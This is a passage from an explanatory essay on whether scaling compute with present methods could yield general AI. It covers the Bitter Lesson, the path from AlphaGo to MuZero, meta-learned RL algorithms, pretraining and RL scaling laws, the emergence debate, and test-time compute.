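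One of Sutton's examples is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. The match is good evidence for search, but weak evidence that designers can leave out human knowledge, because Deep Blue contained plenty of it. Its designers wrote thousands of features for judging a position, grandmasters helped prepare its openings, and learning played little part.

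Speech recognition fits better. In a competition that the US military research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants programmed what they knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states and use statistics to estimate the probability of each state and sound. The statistical methods won and gradually took over the field, though for decades most such systems still used pronunciation dictionaries that people had written. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later relied less on human knowledge.

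The computer scientist Jeff Clune describes three stages of computer vision research in *AI-GAs* (2019). Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. They then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute for neural networks to learn the detectors as well, and the results improved. Sutton acknowledges that these networks kept one important human idea, *convolution*. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

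### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go comes closest to a controlled test, because the AI company DeepMind removed human knowledge from its programs in steps and measured how well each one played. The first famous version, AlphaGo, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. DeepMind had first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then had it improve by playing against itself (Quanta Magazine, 2017).

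AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, had no human games to imitate. DeepMind gave it the rules, a network with random weights and a search procedure. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. The search uses these estimates to look ahead along the most promising lines, and it usually finds a better move than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

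After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that Zero played on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. The older program also had a different network design, so the score does not isolate the effect of removing human games. A better comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and search as Zero but started from human games and used some hand-written features. Zero reached Master's level in 21 days, and after 40 days it won 89 of 100 games against Master. Human games gave a head start, but the program did not need them to reach the highest level.

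AlphaZero, from December 2017, used one method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and dropped a trick that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. It beat the leading chess and shogi programs as well as the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind used computation in place of human examples, with 5,000 chips generating the practice games and another 64 training the network.

All these programs used the rules to work out where each imagined move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict how an action will change that list, what reward will follow and which moves will be good. The list doesn't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions help with planning. MuZero was still superhuman at Go,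 chess and shogi, and it got the best results so far on Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done poorly.

The sequence strongly supports Sutton on the *content* of Go, such as openings and good shapes. People still wrote the search procedure, laid out the network and decided that winning was the goal. They also had a simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner, in as many practice games as DeepMind had the compute to run. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) argue for doing without human knowledge partly because it may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. But much intellectual work also lacks a clear winner and a simulator that takes little compute to run.

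### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei reached a conclusion similar to Sutton's in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believes it. Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, compared with seven factors:

1. the amount of raw compute
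2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can go on driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in RL
6. and 7. two technical measures, normalization and conditioning, that keep the arithmetic stable in a large network

Despite the name, much of the list concerns people's choices about data and objectives. Amodei's example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a relatively small collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its abilities began to carry over to other tasks. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of a statistical method that nobody had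 trained it to use. He expects abilities learned through RL to carry over too, as developers extend training from math contests to code and then to many other tasks.

### Why might large networks generalize?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the strong version, once people have an architecture (a network layout) that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the right components one by one, though each can be scaled up. Only the strong version amounts to the present-methods claim.

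Gwern's argument begins with how hard it is to predict text perfectly. Prediction error can be measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random scores 8. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. People score around 0.7. Near that level, the remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. Choosing "he" or "she" at random, instead of always correctly, adds less than 0.02 bits per character. Removing the last errors requires a model to keep track of who has died, what a freezer does to ice cream and what the characters in a story are plotting.

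A network could in theory lower its loss by memorizing its training data instead of learning general patterns. Gwern argues that large networks do more than memorize because each one contains a vast number of smaller candidate models, whose predictions combine like votes. Candidates that fit accidents in the data err in different directions, so their errors tend to cancel out, and the combined prediction follows simple patterns that fit most of the data.

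For example, a network learning to add could, by Gwern's estimate, store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure would take up. With little data, memorizing is the simpler solution. But there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000 and a trillion pairs below a million. As the examples accumulate, the table of memorized sums keeps growing while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the data.

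Experiments with video games fit this account. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game mastered those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern makes clear that the account is still a conjecture that combines several disputed theories. Gwern also knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's abilities would appear. Before GPT-3, the argument from text prediction reminded Gwern of AIXI, a method that works in theory and is useless in practice. Text prediction might have required more text than exists or networks 100 orders of magnitude larger. GPT-3's performance was evidence that much less text and much smaller networks would do, at least for the abilities it had.

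### Moving the human work elsewhere

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people still contribute their intelligence, only in a different place. They design convolution into a network, because a network that had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would need many orders of magnitude more computation. They choose an architecture and a training procedure for each problem. They also assemble and label millions of images, which Brooks considers as much a way of building in knowledge as programming is.

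Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light, an ability Brooks would build into the network. He also thought the reliance on compute was unsustainable, since only very large companies could afford it, and noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

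Later work has answered some of these objections. Gwern reports that by 2020, image networks without built-in convolution were competitive with the best alternatives when researchers trained them at a large enough scale. People can therefore leave convolution out, but doing so takes more data and compute, as Brooks said it would. Labels turned out to be less necessary than Brooks thought, because in pretraining the next piece of text serves as the right answer. People wrote all that text, which is an enormous human contribution, but they weren't designing an AI when they wrote it. The objection about cost concerns what is affordable, and companies have since paid for training runs far larger than any in 2019. Why networks need so much data is still a puzzle. Amodei admits that models are trained on trillions of words and people learn from far fewer, though he guesses that this will not matter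 in the end.

A reader who commented on Brooks's post thought both men were right, because learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones in vision, but researchers also needed better ways to build knowledge into networks. The difficulty, in the reader's view, was to rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Sutton still wants people to design, but he wants them to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover knowledge. Convolution is arguably one of these, since it contains no knowledge of particular objects such as cats. His real disagreement with Brooks is about how many more such ideas AI will need, and we cannot learn that from the history of chess and Go.

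Sutton's evidence is also selective, because he chose fields where compute-heavy methods had already won and did not count the projects where they failed. Clune describes one such failure in artificial life, where researchers have spent decades running evolution in virtual worlds with very little human knowledge built in, hoping for an explosion of complexity like the one on Earth. As of 2019 they had produced nothing resembling it. Clune blames environments that never changed, since no amount of practice at Go will teach an agent to write poetry. If he is right, a general method with a lot of compute also needs a suitable source of experience.

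Patel similarly objects that companies build special RL tasks to teach models to use particular software, such as a spreadsheet or a web browser. A system that learned as people do, he argues, would not need them. He adds that Sutton himself is not convinced by language models. Amodei replies that the tasks are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalize, as text does in pretraining, and not to cover every skill. If Amodei is right, models should need fewer special tasks for each new skill as training becomes broader.

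### Can the learning algorithm itself be learned?

Clune extends Sutton's lesson to learning algorithms themselves. Learned detectors replaced hand-written ones, and he thinks learned learning algorithms may likewise replace those that people design. He calls a system that would produce general AI this way an *AI-generating algorithm*, and contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers invent dozens or hundreds of components and then work out how to combine them. The AI-generating approach has three pillars.

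The first is to search automatically for network architectures. In 2019, architectures found this way held the records on two standard image tests. But automatic search has not replaced human design. GPT-3 and the language models that followed it use the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

The second pillar is *meta-learning*, in which training produces the learning procedure itself. One approach searches for starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task in a few steps. Another trains a network with a memory on many tasks. Its weights then stay fixed, and it learns each new task through changes in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes.

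The third pillar is to generate training environments automatically, in a useful order. Clune considers this the hardest, partly because nobody knows how to score an environment. Rewarding intelligence directly would not work, because an IQ test cannot guide a search that starts from something like bacteria.

Clune thought this path would probably reach general AI before the manual one, though he was highly uncertain. He also called it the only approach that people can be sure is capable of working, because evolution produced the human mind this way. Shulman and Bostrom warn that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. If so, the approach is still capable of working, but a second attempt might have very little chance of success.

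GPT-3 can pick up a task from its input. This in-context learning is a form of meta-learning that nobody designed. Gwern thinks it arose because the training text contains so many small, slightly different tasks that a model predicts the text better by learning how to pick up tasks in general than by learning each one separately. He quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose team also saw meta-learning emerge in reinforcement learning. Botvinick said "you can't stop it" if a system has a memory and trains on a series of related tasks.

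In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team deliberately produced such learning. Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and some rules, which may be hidden from the agent. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when they come near each other. The agent gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so training favors agents that experiment early and use what they find out.

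With its weights fixed, AdA improved with practice on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 more tasks that researchers wrote by hand, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players, though some of the players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

AdA still depended on a lot of human design. People wrote the world, the language for stating goals and the RL algorithm. They also chose a network that can look back over its stored experience, after finding that a plain recurrent network did not adapt. A recurrent network has to compress its experience into a running summary. AdA did much better when a program selected tasks at the edge of its current ability than when it trained on random tasks. Selecting tasks this way automates part of Clune's third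 pillar, but the program could choose only from tasks that people had made possible. Agents also did better when they could draw on 25 billion tasks rather than 200 million.

AdA's learned procedure is hidden in its activations. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system, DiscoRL, that learns a separate rule for changing an agent's weights. In ordinary RL, people decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and write the formula that turns experience into changes in the weights. In DiscoRL, each agent also makes predictions that nobody has given a meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, reads the agent's predictions and rewards and sets targets for what the agent should have predicted and done. Gradient descent then moves the agent toward those targets.

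The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents train with it at the same time in different games. The researchers measure how well the agents perform after training and calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the result. They make that change and repeat the process. The finished meta-network can train new agents in games that were not used to develop it.

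The rule discovered on 57 Atari games worked without adjustment on two unfamiliar sets of environments. Adding those sets to the training games produced a second rule, Disco103, and both rules worked on further games with very different screens and controls. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best human-designed algorithms on several demanding benchmarks, and it improved as the training games became more numerous and varied. Some of the agents' unlabeled predictions anticipated large rewards. An earlier system, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), learned its rule in toy environments and reached only "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

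This is the best evidence so far for Clune's second pillar, but people designed all 103 training games. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace them with games made from random neural networks, which would combine the second and third pillars. The learned rule trained better agents than an untrained one on all 26 games in the study. But on each of the six games that people had designed, it scored lower on average than DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm. In a lunar landing game, for example, agents scored −185 with the untrained rule, 47 with the learned one and 188 with DQN.

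GREMLIN was a single small run. Its agents took about 225 million steps during discovery, compared with about 34 billion for DiscoRL's first rule, so we can infer little from the result about what the method could do at scale. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points to another open problem. When several agents learn together, each one's updates change what the others experience, which did not happen in DiscoRL's single-player games.

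*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a different approach, developed at Google DeepMind. The AlphaEvolve system uses language models to write and revise code in an evolutionary search. It found algorithms for games with hidden information that outperform the best existing ones. One of the new algorithms is a variant of a method that people had invented.

### Would people build AGI the way evolution built brains?

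The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that automatic search will do most of the design. He is arguing against a picture with three ingredients:

1. People write an *outer* algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches for an *inner* algorithm, as evolution searched for the brain.
2. The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It works out how the inner algorithm functions, and people who look at the result cannot tell why it works.
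3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can answer hard questions without the outer algorithm, just as a person does not need to wait for further evolution.

Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these. He prefers to compare evolution to engineers, the human genome to the code they write, and learning within a lifetime to training. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the cortex has over 100 trillion connections, so nearly everything an adult knows must come from learning.

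One of Byrnes's reasons is precedent. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how animals fly rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks this is no accident, because automatic search suits algorithms that need little computation to run and are hopelessly complicated, such as image classifiers, while learning algorithms need a lot and rest on fairly simple principles. If a candidate needs months to show how well it learns, a search can test only a few dozen, enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new design.

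Byrnes also expects a learned design to run slowly. Suppose the inner algorithm needs to sort a list, and the network can only multiply large tables of numbers. The search might find weights that sort the list through these multiplications, but a programmer who knew that sorting was needed could use the chip's own operations and sort it many times faster.

Language models are the hardest case for him, since training gives them both knowledge and some ability to learn. He sees two obstacles to their becoming AGI with fixed weights. The more a model knows, the less training rewards it for being able to learn. Building up knowledge would also need two solutions, one in the algorithm that changes the weights and another in the activations.

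Several commenters disagreed. One accused Byrnes of ignoring the Bitter Lesson and cited a 2021 study in which an automatic search had rediscovered a well-known RL method. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of information, that humans had written the program's other thousands of lines of code, and that the search's creators had made sure the method was among the options. Another commenter thought that a well-chosen network could run almost any useful algorithm with less than a tenfold loss of speed. This commenter saw the slow progress of meta-learning as a reason to raise the estimated compute from 10²⁸ to 10³³ operations, not to conclude that the approach would fail.

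DiscoRL has since weakened one of Byrnes's points. In 2021 he knew of no learning algorithm that had been found by automatic search, achieved state-of-the-art results and wasn't mostly designed by humans. DiscoRL's rule is a whole neural network, and its creators had to study it to find out what some of its predictions meant. But his point about slow feedback still stands. DiscoRL could learn from many agents because each needed at most 200 million steps in a fast simulated game. Each result would take much longer in a search for a better way to learn medicine or law.

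In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training for another reason. When a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and evolution has only slightly changed the balance of inherited traits. An AI model keeps what it learns during training in its weights. This suggests that the enormous amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much AGI would need.

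The longest exchange in the comments was about whether an AGI must be able to change its own weights while in use. Byrnes thinks so, because new ideas have to build on older ones. Someone who learns to repair bicycles acquires thousands of connected facts, and Byrnes doubts that notes or a long input could make them as easy to use as knowledge stored in the brain's connections. A commenter replied that an AI could keep such knowledge in an external memory without changing its weights, at least for days at a time. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that models are already very good at learning within an input of a million tokens (short pieces of text). He places pretraining between evolution and a person's lifetime learning.

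If Byrnes is right, AGI may need far less compute than evolution used, but it will also need at least one learning algorithm that people have yet to invent. That would support the claim that the necessary compute is within reach, but weaken the claim that present methods are enough. If his critics are right, today's training is already producing the missing algorithm inside the network, and people may not have to invent it.

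## How does performance improve as compute grows?

Researchers can get evidence on whether today's training is enough for general intelligence by giving the same methods more compute and measuring what changes. They have done this for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for the computation a trained model does to answer a single question.

### Power laws in pretraining

To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes, plot their loss against the compute, and fit a formula to the points. The formula then gives an estimate for a model too expensive to train as an experiment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with networks of up to 1.5 billion weights, trained on up to 23 billion tokens, or pieces of text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute and had plenty of text, the loss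 followed a *power law*:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

In a power law, multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, wherever on the curve one starts. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. To halve the loss, the compute has to grow by a factor *k* for which *k*^(−0.05) is one half:

*k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

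The improvement is regular but requires very large increases in compute. Kaplan and colleagues report that the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This fits Sutton's and Amodei's view that scale matters more than clever design, although all the networks in that comparison shared one human design, the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve but pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure which word comes next.

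### Dividing a budget between size and data

Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to read less text. Kaplan and colleagues' results favored size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times as many weights and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that weights and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

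loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The term *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of weights. *A* sets its size, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *b* do the same for the extra loss from limited data. All five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses, and they would change with different text or a different way of splitting it into tokens.

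Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from how they set the step size in gradient descent. Developers usually shrink the step size toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. This made short training look less useful than it was.

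Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing two models trained with the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored higher on a large range of tests and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Dividing the same compute better between model size and training data can thus improve a model.

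The advice was right, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, which made it stop too early. They had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13%. Their constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula agrees with Chinchilla:

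loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, *N* × *D* must equal 10²⁴ / 6, or about 1.67 × 10²³. Here are three ways to spend it:

| Weights | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 billion | 17.4 trillion | 0.163 | 0.030 | 2.01 |
| 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.96 |
| 960 billion | 174 billion | 0.033 | 0.161 | 2.01 |

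The middle row shows the best division, at about 18 tokens per weight. This ratio barely changes with the budget because the two exponents are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the change depends on the difference between them. With a hundred times more compute, a developer would use roughly ten times as many weights and tokens, and the loss would fall from 1.96 to 1.88.

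The total loss falls only slightly because most of it is the fixed 1.82. The part that training can remove falls by more than half, from 0.14 to 0.06. Under this formula, halving the removable part takes about 49 times the compute, and halving the total is impossible. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, halving the total takes a millionfold increase in compute. The two formulas describe similar measurements but give different predictions far beyond them.

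Such disagreements can arise even between fits of the same formula to the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, which better software can fix, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly found that the formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap to the larger models widens. Extending a loss curve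 to 100 or 1,000 times more compute can therefore produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

### What a falling loss leaves out

A developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and an ability may affect very few of them. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model learns to add, so that its probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, the loss on that token falls by 4.6. The average falls by only 0.000046, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

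Scores on particular tasks do not follow pretraining loss uniformly either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing data on how the two relate and found that scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

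The most disputed cases involve sudden improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In the GPT-3 family, scores on a test of short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Better data can lower the amount of compute at which an ability emerges.

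One of the examples, a test called Word in Context, bears directly on the present-methods claim. A model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw a single example, and neither did Chinchilla. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. But PaLM scored above chance without that change, using about five times as much compute as the largest of the earlier models. More scale fixed what had looked like a flaw in the method. Flat early scores therefore reveal little about whether more scale would help, because a task that present methods can never solve would have produced the same scores.

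### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and 95%, the score goes from 0.03% to 3%, 33% and 77%. The model gets steadily better at individual digits, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. On a test of a few hundred questions, 0.03% would look like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that claimed abilities stopped looking emergent under other metrics or with better statistics. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

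*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answers rose even while their scores stayed near chance. But an all-or-nothing metric would not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly get better, and some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

Later work found that some jumps remain even when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigns to the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, in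 which scores jumped even though the metric gave partial credit.

By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. It leaves open which sudden changes in behavior come from a change in a model's internal mechanisms. The metric may not matter much to a user, because a skill that improves gradually can still become useful suddenly. For example, someone who needs a correct total gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five.

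*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on predicting abilities when scores are near zero by making the test easier in small steps. One method is to show the model a worked solution with some of its words hidden. A small model that never solves a problem alone may solve it with half the words visible. In the researchers' data, more help acted much like more scale, so they could fit one formula to both and then calculate a larger model's score without help.

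One study used hints to forecast how a family of models would score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Without hints, the models' scores stayed at the level of noise until 10²² FLOP of training compute, and the largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, got 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point. In the best hinted version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using only models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, that version's forecast was within 3 points. Across several families of models and harder tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs a test and either worked solutions or a stronger model, so it can't forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test or that no person or model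 yet has.

### A different curve for reinforcement learning

The loss in pretraining can keep falling by small amounts for a long time, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of RL on math problems:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

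The letters have new meanings here. *R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, *R*₀ is its starting value and *C* is the compute spent on RL. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches as *C* grows. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

For example, a model might have a starting success rate of 0.21, a ceiling of 0.61, *B* = 1 and a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Only the ceiling comes from Khatri and colleagues; the other values are illustrative. The success rate would be 0.25 at 500 GPU-hours, 0.41 at 5,000, 0.57 at 50,000 and 0.61 at 500,000. Going from 500 to 5,000 GPU-hours adds 16 percentage points, while going from 50,000 to 500,000 adds about 3.

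Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with eight billion weights, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that many common choices in the training recipe changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. Some choices did move the ceiling. For example, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the network's last layer more precisely reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

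The rival formula is *log-linear*, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks, and that other companies have published it for math contests. In the example above, a straight line that touches the S-curve at its midpoint rises by 23 points per tenfold increase. The line gives 0.64 at 50,000 GPU-hours, close to the S-curve's 0.57, but 0.87 at 500,000 and 1.10 at five million. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so a log-linear law must eventually fail, though it may hold over the whole range of compute that a developer can afford.

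In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two formulas. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on math problems and another on math and coding problems. They fitted both formulas to each copy's first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the math-only model stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on math and code leveled off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

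Both formulas predicted math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts mainly on problems like those in training, so the newer result suggests RL is easier to predict on familiar material. Neither study extrapolated far. Cheng and colleagues' runs ended at almost twice the compute used for fitting, and Khatri and colleagues' longest run ended at exactly twice, less than a third of an order of magnitude.

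### What would a ceiling mean?

If the ceiling of 0.61 is real, that model would never exceed 61% on those problems, however long its developers continued the same training. If every system people could build with present methods had a ceiling below AGI, more compute would not get them to AGI, and the present-methods claim would be false.

Khatri and colleagues' result is far from showing that. Their formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, but under the present-methods claim, developers can change both. In their experiments, a larger model raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic also raised it, and that isn't a fundamentally new idea. The ceiling is also an extrapolation. Before a run levels off, a curve with a ceiling and a line without one can fit the data equally well.

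A more serious possibility is that RL only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, in which case pretraining would set the limit. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. After RL, their model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Still, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether these strategies were new or merely rare. The case for reaching AGI through compute would be much weaker if performance hit a ceiling that remained even as developers enlarged the model, broadened the data and fixed the training recipe. Studies so far have varied these factors too little to test this.

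The constant *E* in the pretraining formula is also a limit, but it does not count against the claim. A model that reached it would predict the text as well as possible, which would require knowing much more than any one person does.

### Compute spent on the answer

Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason at length, check its work or start again. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens, not counting the extra compute needed for long inputs. That is one five-millionth of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers could use much more compute on an important question.

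The simplest way to use more compute is to let a model attempt each problem repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues measured how many problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the original model solved 3.8% of the problems with one attempt and 34.0% within 1,024. After reinforcement learning (RL) on math, it solved 9.9% and 51.0%. If the original model had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. The problems must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and on many of them its chance was probably below one in a thousand. On several other tests, especially in math, RL raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024.

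In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model can work much longer on one attempt. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the limit was 5 million tokens, compared with a usual limit of 64,000. When the record of a model's work became too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and in one of two conditions the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

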